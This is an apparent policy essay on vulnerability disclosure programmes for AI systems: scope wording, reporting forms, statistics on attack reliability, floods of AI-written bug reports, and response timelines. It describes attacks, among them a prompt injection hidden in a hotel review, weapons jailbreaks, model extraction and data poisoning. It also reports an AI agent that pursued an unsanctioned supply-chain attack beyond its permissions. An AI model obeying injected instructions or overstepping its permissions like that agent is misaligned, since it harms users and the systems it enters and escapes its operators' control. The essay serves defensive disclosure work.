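| A model gives a false answer | Out | In, but usually minor | Usually a feedback form |
| An agent exceeds its permissions | In | In | Security team |

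A policy should clearly cover the theft of the files, because confidential information reached someone with no right to it, whether or not a language model was involved. Google and OpenAI both accept reports of such attacks. A policy that lists "prompt injection" as out of scope, as four in the study did, risks turning away a report of stolen data because the finder used that term. It would be better to exclude only prompt injections that harm no one.

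A jailbreak in the attacker's own session often needs no more than a feedback form. If a customer gets a booking assistant to swear, only that customer sees it. But if the assistant has tools, a customer could persuade it to issue a refund they aren't owed, which takes money without authority even though the customer has stayed within their own session. The policy's scope should therefore depend on what the session could reach, as well as whose it was.

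A universal jailbreak for weapons information also takes place in the attacker's own session, but the people it puts at risk are not users of the system. This case exposes the main weakness of Google's test. Someone who counts only security properties must either exclude it or accept that the safeguard is a form of access control. The second answer is more plausible when a developer has built filters specifically to withhold this information and would treat their failure as an emergency.

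A developer can fairly ignore a jailbreak that only repeats an encyclopaedia, because the information is available elsewhere. That reason doesn't apply to a jailbreak that gives detailed, accurate help across many questions, which is what Anthropic asks for in its programme. The finder may be unable to judge how much the answers add to what is already available, so the developer should do so after receiving the report.

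Model extraction means obtaining a model's confidential architecture or weights, for instance by sending it carefully chosen queries. It breaches the vendor's confidentiality rather than a user's. Google limits its scope to exact extraction of a confidential model, which excludes approximate copies and anything taken from a public model. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept these reports so consistently because their own intellectual property is at stake. That would also help explain why vendors accept reports of harm to outsiders less consistently.

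Poisoned training data breaches integrity, but the breach can be hard to see because the attacker may not break into anything. They may only edit a public web page that the developer later collects. This still violates the developer's rule that outsiders may not plant hidden behaviour in its model. Google accepted reports of poisoning only where the model's output changed a victim's account or data. A finder who notices malicious entries in a public dataset couldn't show such a change, and might have no access to the model trained on that dataset. A policy should therefore accept evidence from the data alone.

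A false answer is normally a quality problem. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon as seeing "no clear application security impact" in such cases. If the booking assistant wrongly tells a traveller that they need no visa, the traveller may miss a holiday, and the company should want to know, but its security team can do little. A policy should cover two exceptions. The first is a false answer that an attacker can cause in other people's sessions, such as a fake support number. The second is an error by a model that works as a security control, such as one that decides whether a file is malicious. Google accepted reports of such errors if an attacker could trigger them reliably.

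An AI agent may exceed its permissions without any attacker being involved. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an "unsanctioned supply-chain attack", an attack through software that others depend on. AISI treated this as an alignment failure, meaning that the model pursued something its operators did not want. A policy that covers only malicious behaviour by people would exclude such a case, but it fits easily within the ISO/IEC 29147:2018 definition of a vulnerability, which does not depend on anyone's intent. The finder may well be someone who has never used the product but whose system the agent has entered.

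### Separate programmes for safeguard bypasses

In a joint blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*, which Cyber Tzar's listing (2025) dates to 2 September 2025, the NCSC and AISI made a proposal for handling serious jailbreaks separately. They considered how far the approach of the NCSC's toolkit could help with bypasses of AI safeguards. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, says they called two such arrangements a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. The names suggest that the two differ in the same way as a bug bounty and an ordinary disclosure policy.

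Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises several principles set out by the two bodies. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

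According to Rowe, developers must have "robust and mature approaches to security management and responsible disclosure" before they invite reports of bypasses, because otherwise they may mishandle the bypasses that people report. Triage could also take a lot of staff time. A company that loses track of reports about ordinary flaws, as Eurostar and Lovable did, would gain little from inviting hundreds of jailbreak reports.

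But the precondition makes most sense for a programme that invites people to attack a model. Even an immature company should have a contact for reports, because finders will come across serious bypasses whether or not it is ready. It can at least give them an address and pass what it receives to the supplier of its model.

The case for separate programmes is less clear from the finder's point of view. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) quotes the joint post, which includes "agent hijacking, and indirect prompt injection" among the ways to bypass a safeguard. The injection that steals a user's files would therefore count as both a safeguard bypass and a security vulnerability, and finders should not have to work out which programme to report it to. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect because its safety and security teams can move a report between their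 two programmes.

The proposal does not specify how public such programmes should be. In passages quoted by Parsons, an executive at the bug bounty company Intigriti, the NCSC observes that open programmes bring more varied submissions and that invitation-only ones "make it easier to manage risks". It suggests that a hybrid might combine these advantages by letting anyone take part and giving trusted testers extra access. Parsons recommends public programmes with narrow scopes as one way to limit risk. His company sells bug bounty services, but the suggestion fits what developers have since done. For example, Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks is open to anyone and covers one model.

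Barton-Cooper and Gleave want channels that stay open all year and cover several kinds of serious harm. They argue that outside the private bounties there is no safe way to report a jailbreak for weapons information. That goes a little too far for Anthropic, whose disclosure policy gives a public address for jailbreaks. But the policy's promises to finders concern vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether someone who writes to the other address can rely on them. (The confidentiality terms of the private bounties are a separate problem.)

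In their joint post, the NCSC and AISI also leave open how developers should judge the severity of a bypass when they do not know how customers will use the model, and how developers should cooperate when the same bypass works on several companies' models. They add that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

### Wording for a scope clause

A scope clause can combine the strengths of both positions by naming effects first and listing AI methods only as examples. It should separate serious safeguard bypasses from ordinary complaints about content, and make the vendor responsible for sorting reports. Each organisation has to fill in the parts in square brackets.

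> This policy covers [websites, apps, programming interfaces and AI systems], including the models, instructions, data and tools that our AI systems use. We want reports of any security vulnerability that lets someone read, change or delete data without permission; act through another person's account; obtain a confidential model; tamper with a model's training data; cause a model to mislead other users; defeat a model that we use as a security control; or make our service unavailable. This applies whatever the cause, including instructions hidden in content that a model reads. We also want to know if an AI system goes beyond its permissions, even if nobody attacked it. We accept reports of safeguard bypasses, which are methods that get one of our models to give substantial help with [serious harms, such as weapons capable of mass casualties or attacks on computer systems]. These reports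 should describe the method but leave out harmful details that we do not need to recognise the problem. Answers that are merely wrong, rude or off topic should be reported through [feedback form]. We accept reports of failures that happen only some of the time or that we may not be able to fix completely. Anyone unsure which kind of problem they have found can send it to [security contact], and we will pass it to the right team.

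A company that builds on someone else's model should add the supplier's name and reporting page to its policy, and state that finders may write to both companies. The travel company could then shorten the paragraph on safeguard bypasses, since its supplier is better placed to judge them, but it should still promise to forward any reports of them it receives. A developer with a bounty can use a separate page to list what it pays for, so that finders don't assume the policy covers only those failures.

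## Reporting channels and what a report should contain

Even when a policy's scope is clear, a finder still has to work out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems belonging to AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or could not tell which one applied to a particular flaw. Ordinary customers presumably know even less than these specialists.

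### A security.txt file for an AI company

The NCSC suggests putting the contact route on a "Contact us", privacy or security page and publishing a security.txt file. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes the file in RFC 9116. The UK government's Data Standards Authority endorsed it in March 2023, according to *Advocating security.txt across UK government* (2023).

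Suppose the developer that supplies the travel company's model is called Larch AI. Its file could be this short:

```
# We welcome reports about our models as well as our websites.
Contact: https://larch.example/report
Contact: mailto:security@larch.example
Policy: https://larch.example/disclosure-policy
Encryption: https://larch.example/pgp-key.txt
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:59:00Z
```

- The line that starts with # is a comment for human readers. RFC 9116 has no field for AI models, so a comment is an easy way to tell finders that the company wants reports about them.
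- `Contact` is where to report. Larch AI lists its web form first because it prefers the form to email.
- `Policy` links to the vulnerability disclosure policy.
- `Encryption` links to a public key, which lets a finder encrypt an email so that only Larch AI can read it. This field is optional.
- `Expires` is the date after which finders should no longer trust the file. The NCSC recommends a date less than a year ahead, so somebody has to check at least once a year that the addresses still work.

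RFC 9116 requires only the `Contact` and `Expires` fields in a `security.txt` file, but the NCSC also treats `Policy` as a key field. The file belongs in the `.well-known` folder at the root of the domain, with a copy on each subdomain, such as those for Larch AI's chatbot and API.

People who use the model through the travel company's website, or who run a downloaded copy, may never visit the developer's site, where the security.txt file is. Larch AI should therefore repeat the file's contact details in the documentation that accompanies each model.

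### Anonymous, tracked and staffed

Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared let finders stay anonymous: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Anonymity encourages people who fear retaliation to report, but makes it harder for staff to ask them questions. A form can reduce this problem by giving finders a reference number and password they can use to read messages and reply.

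Some organisations want to know more about their finders. The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data, wants every finder to have an account so that maintainers can block people who abuse the reporting system and limit how often new accounts submit reports (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). An AI company could accept anonymous reports and still deal first with reports from finders whose earlier reports were good.

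Stenberg's list also includes private discussion with the finder, notes visible only to the security team, labels, and publication of every closed report, including incorrect ones. Email provides almost none of this. The maintainers found it hard to see how many of their many open cases still needed attention, and they now refuse reports by email. They also tried the reporting feature on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, for about a month. GitHub emailed the full text of each report to the team, with no way to turn this off, which could have exposed details of unfixed flaws. An AI company should check its own form for the same fault. A notification needs only the reference number and a link, since the transcript may contain a working attack.

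Someone also has to read the reports, as the automatic reply from xAI's safety mailbox showed. When curl's maintainers could not keep up, they gave two weeks' notice that the project would handle no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026 (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

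A published reopening date is better for finders than a mailbox nobody reads, because they can plan around it. But curl could safely stop accepting reports for a month partly because serious flaws in it are rare; as of May, its most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. A company whose AI agent handles customers' email could not safely do the same.

### One intake or separate ones?

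Companies have good reasons to separate security reports from safety reports. Judging whether a model has given real help with a pathogen requires different expertise than judging a database flaw, and fewer people should see the evidence in the pathogen case.

Separate reporting channels burden finders because a prompt injection can fit more than one. Longpre and colleagues note that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that several of OpenAI's options may cover the same problem.

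FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts every kind of flaw through one form and sorts them with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The software uses the answers to the first two questions to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A prompt injection that nobody has exploited is a vulnerability, and it becomes a security incident once someone uses it to steal something. Finders can usually answer these questions from what they saw, but to answer "Is this a security or a safety issue?" they would need to know how the company is organised.

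One form with separate teams behind it therefore seems the best arrangement. Whoever reads the reports first must be able to recognise both kinds, which is difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team. The two report having to contact people they knew on those teams to get attention for their findings, but most finders have no such contacts.

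A misrouted report does the most damage when the wrong team closes it, as HackerOne's staff did with the reports about Lovable. To prevent this, a company can forbid staff to close a report as "not ours" until another team has accepted it. The report should keep its original number and date when it moves, so that the finder can follow it and the response time doesn't restart. The company should also review a sample of rejected reports every month. The first report about Lovable arrived in February and the problem became public in April, so a check in March might have caught the mistake.

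### Why a thumbs-down is not enough

Most chatbots have a button for rating an answer. Google's thumbs-down, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried, offers labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but users cannot find out what happened to their report. Google also has a form for legal problems, on which users explain why the content is unlawful in their country, but someone who has found a jailbreak for weapons information may not know of any law that the answer breaks. Google warns that submitting the form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

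A rating also applies to a single answer, so the developer could block that answer and leave a universal jailbreak working. Software probably sorts most ratings because there are so many, so a report of a dangerous method may look like another complaint from someone who disliked an answer. People who use the model through a programming interface have no rating button, and neither does someone whose server an AI agent has broken into.

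One advantage of the button over an ordinary form is that it is attached to the conversation. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted session identifiers, ideally through an automatically generated link, so they could find the conversation in their logs. A company could add a "Report a serious problem" option beneath the thumbs-down that opens the vulnerability form with the session identifier already filled in.

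### The fields of an AI report

The NCSC's example report has eight parts: title, asset, weakness, severity, description, steps to reproduce, impact and contact details. Only the asset, description and steps are mandatory. For a website, the asset can be a web address, but identifying an AI product takes more detail. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, version, access route and location to fix a flaw. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

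The table adds the details that matter for AI, with a report about a prompt injection hidden in a hotel review as the example.

| Field | Why staff need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | A product can keep its name while the model changes | Booking assistant; underlying model unknown |
| Date, time and session identifier | Staff can find the conversation and the version then running | 4 December 2026, 14:10 UTC, session 7F3A |
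| Access route and country | Filters and legal duties may differ | Website, from Ireland |
| Settings | Randomness and extended thinking can change the result | Defaults |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions may cause the flaw or prevent it | Not visible to the finder |
| Tools enabled | They determine how much harm the model can do | Booking search and email |
| Full transcript and any hidden text | A summary may leave out the words that mattered | Attached, with the hotel review |
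| Attempts and successes | They show how reliable the attack is | 6 of 10, same wording, new conversation each time |
| Other models affected | Another company may need to know | Worked on one other assistant; no others tested |
| Who already knows | A public flaw is more urgent | Also sent to Larch AI; nothing published |

Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that the last item is critical for setting priorities. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collected it.

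Recipients want more detail than finders want to provide. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30, of which six are mandatory: an identifier for the reporter (who can stay anonymous), the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time.

Unlike the NCSC, Longpre and colleagues make steps to reproduce optional, which is the better choice for AI. A customer who once saw a stranger's itinerary may never get the assistant to show it again, and a mandatory field would make them invent steps or give up. Finders also need to be able to answer "unknown", because they usually can't see the system prompt of someone else's product, and academic researchers pointed out that outsiders often can't know whether training data or a system prompt caused a failure. For a hosted service,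 staff can look up most of the missing details if they have the session identifier. The developer has no session log when the finder runs a downloaded model, so the settings in the report matter much more.

### Sending dangerous output

A full transcript is usually the best evidence, but sometimes finders should not send one. Possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material, including synthetic images, can itself be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave finders guidance on this. In such cases, FLARE-AI's form stops the ordinary report and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

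Child safety experts suggested splitting reports that involve child sexual abuse material in two. The finder would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that body's instructions, and send the developer a separate report with no sensitive material. Some experts would also remove free text from the developer's report, because a detailed description could itself be illegal. A disclosure policy should state that finders must not send the material to the company, and should link to the right authority.

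Every copy of instructions for a weapon is a risk, even where it is lawful to have one. The finder can start by sending the method and a few redacted extracts, as Barton-Cooper did with xAI. If the developer needs more, it can name a person to receive it and provide an encrypted upload. Often it won't need more, because its own staff can run the method and see the result. Redaction also works for personal data. A booking reference and the first letter of a surname are enough for the travel company to confirm that an itinerary leaked.

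### Six successes in ten tries

OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty sets the 50% threshold for attacks that hijack a user's agent. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the programme's terms, which are more flexible. They require a flaw to be "consistently reproducible" but accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the finder shows that the result was not a fluke. Neither the announcement nor the quoted terms give the minimum number of attempts needed to make a percentage meaningful.

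Suppose the hotel-review attack worked in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed rate is 60%, which seems to pass. But ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck, and a confidence interval shows how much. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, has these limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the attack's true rate could easily be below half. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%, and its lower end is just above the threshold.

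Ten attempts are too few to show reliably whether an attack succeeds at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least five times in ten about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will succeed fewer than five times about 17% of the time. A company would need about 100 attempts to be confident in the result. Asking the finder to run them all makes little sense if the policy also bans high volumes of requests. It would be easier for the finder to report the result of ten attempts and for the company to run the other 90 on its own systems.

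These calculations assume that every attempt happens under the same conditions and that one result doesn't affect the next. Finders should therefore start a new conversation each time, keep the wording fixed and count the failures. Someone who tries 20 wordings and reports only the best one will overstate the rate. The company may also change a filter between attempts, which is another reason to record the times.

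The forum post calls the 50% threshold "far too high of a burden" because a group seeking help with a weapon needs only one success. That is a good reason to accept reports below the threshold, though not necessarily to pay for them. The post also reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with an average recent payout of $250. These figures don't show that the threshold excludes good reports. According to the post, the most likely explanation for them is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust.

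A disclosure policy shouldn't require a minimum success rate. Staff can weigh the rate against the harm, and a single success should be enough when the harm is severe. If the finder supplies a session identifier, the company can often confirm from its logs that the reported behavior occurred, even if it can't reproduce it.

### FLARE-AI and standard flaw reports

A 2025 proposal from many of the researchers behind FLARE-AI, summarised by Stanford CRFM, called for standard AI flaw reports. It also called for developers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws, protect finders legally and share infrastructure for passing reports on. Its definition of a flaw resembles the 2018 ISO definition of a vulnerability, but covers safety and "other undesirable effects" as well as security.

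FLARE-AI puts much of this into practice. A finder works through eight steps, seeing only the questions that apply, and can download the finished report without the site storing it. The file is in a standard machine-readable format, so the finder can send the same report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

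At its release on 1 July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One connection is to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling reports. According to CMU, experts there review incoming reports and can arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports of real flaws, but they left measuring the tool's effects to future work. An AI company can still benefit from using the same fields in its own reporting form.

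The tool could also make an existing problem worse by sending a bad report to a dozen companies at once. Security researchers warned during the consultation that reports differing only in a few words of a prompt could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies.

### Reports written by AI

Makers of ordinary software have already received such floods of reports, and curl's case is the best documented. The project began paying for reports in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Over 15% of submissions proved to be vulnerabilities in earlier years, but less than 5% did in 2025, as people sent in AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had not happened. Curl's experience in 2025 was not typical, since similar paid programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails saw no meaningful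 increase in the volume of reports over the same period, according to Stenberg.

The curl maintainers ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Submissions fell sharply, then rose again from March, when their quality was much higher. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, gives a confirmed rate of 15–16% and reports that maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django saw the same trend. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) attributes the July closure to a confirmed rate below 5%, but that was the 2025 figure. By the summer, the maintainers were struggling with the number of credible reports.

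The curl project received about ten reports a day for a week in October (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). It then changed its policy. Since 26 October, finders have had to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub, and only more serious reports stay private (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Over 90% of recent submissions had been rated below "high" severity.

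Other programmes stopped taking some reports. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused submissions on 27 March because fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

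That seems to contradict Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), which describes AI-assisted reports to curl as typically accurate, though much too wordy. Part of the difference may be that Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. Google and curl may also define a good report differently. In November, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects, which curl had asked to join, sent the maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. By 14 November they had confirmed five and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. A programme that counted only vulnerabilities would have classed nearly nine in ten of these findings as invalid, although most of them identified something worth fixing.

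The table shows how curl's countermeasures worked. The results of the first three come from the Linux news site LWN.

| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask finders to declare AI use | Honest answers on three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it |
| Ban people who send AI-written reports | They could open a new account the next day |
| Shame them publicly | Helped somewhat |
| Stop paying | Submissions fell for about a month, then rose past their earlier level |
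| Charge a fee to report | Rejected as hard to run and likely to put off genuine finders |
| Close for a month | A rest for the maintainers; the high volume returned by October |
| Handle minor reports in public | More than 50 reports in under three weeks; too early to judge |

An AI company should not ban AI-written reports, because it couldn't enforce the ban and would miss reports of real vulnerabilities. The difficulty now is assessing reports, which takes hours to days for each one, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Companies that host their own models have one advantage over Stenberg's project, curl, because they can check a transcript against their logs and quickly reject an invented one.

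Handling minor reports in public would suit AI systems less well, because anyone could copy a working prompt injection from a public page and use it until the company had a fix. Public handling could work for odd or mistaken answers that are of no use to an attacker.

A policy can put most of the checking on the finder, whatever tools they used:

> You may use AI tools to find a problem or write your report. Before you send it, please run the steps yourself and tell us how many times you tried them and how many times they worked. If you saw the problem only once, say so and give us the time and session identifier. Send one problem per report, and begin with a summary of no more than 200 words. We may limit how many open reports each person can have, but the limit does not apply to problems that are causing serious harm now.

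## Response timelines: acknowledgement, triage, resolution and publication

A finder who has sent a report wants to know whether anyone has received it, whether the vendor accepts it, when the problem will be resolved, and when the public may hear about it. The answers can come days or months apart, so each needs its own deadline. A vendor that promises to "respond within 48 hours" has committed only to confirming receipt.

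### Four clocks

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The report arrives | The vendor confirms to the finder that it has the report | Vendor |
| Triage | The report arrives | Staff tell the finder whether the report is valid and who will deal with it | Vendor, though it may need answers from the finder |
| Resolution | The report arrives, or staff confirm it | The vendor completes a remedy or explains why it won't make one | Vendor, unless only a supplier can make the change |
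| Publication | The finder notifies the vendor | Someone publishes the details | Finder, unless an agreement says otherwise |

An automatic reply can stop the acknowledgement clock within seconds, so a policy should promise a reply from a person.

The start of the triage period can be ambiguous. The NCSC template gives an organisation five working days to respond to a report and ten to triage it. The ten days most naturally run from submission, but an organisation could claim that they start when it responds, which would allow up to 15 working days in total.

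It is fairer to measure resolution time from the day a report arrives than from the day the vendor's staff confirm it, because a vendor can make the second figure look better by confirming slowly. The vendor can reasonably exclude time spent waiting for the finder to answer a question, if it tells the finder it is doing so.

The publication period runs alongside acknowledgement, triage and resolution, and doesn't depend on their completion. CERT/CC generally counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't postpone publication by leaving the message unread.

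### What vendors promise

On its page about assigning CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It gives updates when it has something noteworthy to share, and discusses a publication date once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. The three-day target doesn't cover jailbreaks, which are outside the page's scope. OpenAI's separate *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025) gives no timelines in days. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report.

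Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It also promises to make its best efforts to confirm a remediation strategy "within an established timeline", but doesn't publish that timeline. Its bounty rules of May 2026 include the three-day commitment but not the phrase about a timeline.

| Policy | Acknowledgement | Triage | Resolution | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
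| NCSC template | 5 working days | Aims for 10 working days | No date | On request, after resolution |
| Sotiropoulos's open-model example | 48 hours | No date | No date, though his guide asks for one | No date |
| OpenAI | Aims for 3 business days | No date | No date | Agreed after a fix or mitigation |
| Anthropic | 3 business days | "Promptly" | No date | After written notice from Anthropic |

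None of these policies gives a number of days for anything after triage.

### What finders impose

Organisations that look for flaws in other people's software set their own publication deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after notifying the vendor, whether or not a fix exists (Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 45 days. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days, grants no extensions and stays out of disclosure programmes that prohibit publication (VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*).

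AI developers now also report flaws that their models find in other companies' software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers similar findings, but OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines".

| Who reports | Default publication | If attackers are already exploiting the flaw | Extensions |
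|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May be earlier | Negotiable |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Five exceptions in 12 years |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | 14 days if a fix is progressing, or 7 if attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | May publish | Not needed |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

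Anthropic therefore holds others to a stricter standard than it accepts itself. From January, a maintainer who receives a serious report from Anthropic will normally have 30 days. Someone who reports an equally serious flaw to Anthropic gets no date and must stay silent until the company writes. Anthropic says it supports finders' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but that right is hard to use without a date. A finder could reasonably propose the company's own 30 or 45 days when sending the report.

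### One report, received on 1 October 2026

Suppose a finder reports the hotel-review prompt injection to the travel company on Thursday 1 October 2026.

| Date | Period | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 3 October | 48 hours | Someone reads the mailbox at weekends |
| Tuesday 6 October | 3 business days | Someone replies, even if the usual reader is on leave |
| Thursday 8 October | 5 working days | As above, with a little more slack |
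| Thursday 15 October | 10 working days | Someone has reproduced the attack, rated it and assigned it |
| Saturday 31 October | 30 days | A remedy is in place by the Friday |
| Sunday 15 November | 45 days | The same, again by the Friday |
| Wednesday 30 December | 90 days | A remedy is in place before Christmas, and someone can answer questions in the holidays |

The dates for working days assume no public holidays. For an American company that observes Columbus Day on 12 October, ten working days would end on 16 October. A policy should state which holiday calendar it follows.

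For a team of two, the 48-hour promise means each person is on call every other weekend. The five-day promise is much easier to keep, because a check every Monday would just about satisfy it if the team never missed one.

Triage takes skilled people's time, so the triage deadline is the one a team is most likely to miss as reports increase. If each report takes half a day to assess and each of the two people can spare one day a week, they can assess four reports a week. If five arrive each week, the queue grows by one a week, and after eight weeks a new report has to wait two weeks. From then on, the team will miss the ten-day target for nearly every report. It would do better to promise ten days for reports of serious harm and longer for the rest.

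Answering status queries under the NCSC's limit also takes more time than it seems to. A finder who asked every 14 days would write six times before 30 December. With 20 open reports, the team could receive two such messages every working day. Sending every finder a short update on a fixed day would take less time, and finders wouldn't have to ask.

The travel company may also depend on Larch AI, the model's developer. If the travel company takes until 12 October to trace the flaw to the model and forward the report, a 90-day publication period that began on 1 October leaves Larch AI 79 days, and a 30-day period leaves it 19. The finder may agree to restart the count for Larch AI, but has little reason to if the delay arose because the travel company didn't act on the report.

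### Should a vendor promise a fix date?

The NCSC tells organisations that they don't need to "commit to timescales" when they update a finder. Sotiropoulos wants the published policy to include a timeline for resolution. The NCSC's advice is about messages on individual cases, so a company can follow both by publishing a general target without committing to a date for a particular flaw. A company that gives no timeline anywhere doesn't follow Sotiropoulos's advice.

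Vendors have good reasons to avoid promising dates for fixes. They can't predict how long every fix will take, and a deadline can encourage a poor fix. If Larch AI has promised a remedy by Friday, the quickest way to meet the deadline is to block the exact wording of the reported prompt, which leaves rephrased versions working.

Deadlines may also distort priorities. When Project Zero consulted vendors about shorter deadlines, the vendors worried that they would fix flaws with deadlines before more severe flaws that had none, and that vendors who couldn't meet a deadline would stop trying (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Both objections apply equally to deadlines that a vendor sets for itself.

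Without a target date, a finder can't tell whether a vendor is slow or has forgotten the report. Even well-connected finders have this problem. Gleave's organisation tests models for many of the leading developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers set the timing of safeguard updates "unilaterally" and don't guarantee to act on a finding. A published target also helps the vendor's security staff, who often need engineers from other teams to make the change. Customers whose data is at risk have no say in how long the vendor takes.

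The objections are strong against guaranteeing a complete fix by a certain day. They are much weaker against a date for a decision, or for limiting the danger in the meantime. The travel company could therefore write:

> A member of our team will reply within 5 working days and tell you within 10 whether we have confirmed the problem. Within 30 days of receiving your report, we will tell you what we plan to do and when, or why we do not plan a fix. If people's data or safety is at risk, we will aim to limit the danger within those 30 days, even if a full fix takes longer. We will update you at least every 14 days until we close the report. If we miss a date, we will give you the reason and a new date.

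The 30 days match the shortest deadline that outside finders have announced for flaws that nobody is exploiting. Separate legal deadlines may apply once attackers exploit a flaw.

### What resolution can mean for a model

Even in ordinary software, people disagree about when a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero and a vendor often exchange several messages before they agree that it is, especially when outsiders can't see the code. Vendors have also begun trying remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. Project Zero still tracks fixes, but its publication date stopped depending on them in November 2026.

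Flaws in a model have even more possible remedies, most of them partial. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Example | Time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The assistant can no longer look up other customers' bookings | Hours to days | Little, if the patch covers every route to the data |
| Filter | Software removes hotel reviews that contain instructions | Hours to days | Rephrased attacks, and some honest reviews lost |
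| Changed system prompt | The operator tells the model to treat reviews only as information | Minutes to hours | The model may still obey hidden instructions |
| Retraining | Larch AI trains the model to ignore instructions in reviews | Weeks to months | Older versions in use elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | The company switches off the email tool or returns to an earlier model | Minutes to hours | A lost feature, or the earlier model's own flaws |
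| Accepted risk | The company warns users and changes nothing else | At once | The whole flaw |

A company can combine these, for example by switching off the email tool today, adding a filter this week and waiting for a retrained model. It has to prepare the quick remedies in advance. Sotiropoulos suggests that chatbot operators plan to temporarily disable automated answers, switch to a backup model supplier, or fall back on pre-written messages. For poisoned training data, he recommends returning to an earlier saved copy of the model that has passed its tests. He adds that this isn't always possible and that the developer may have to train a new model.

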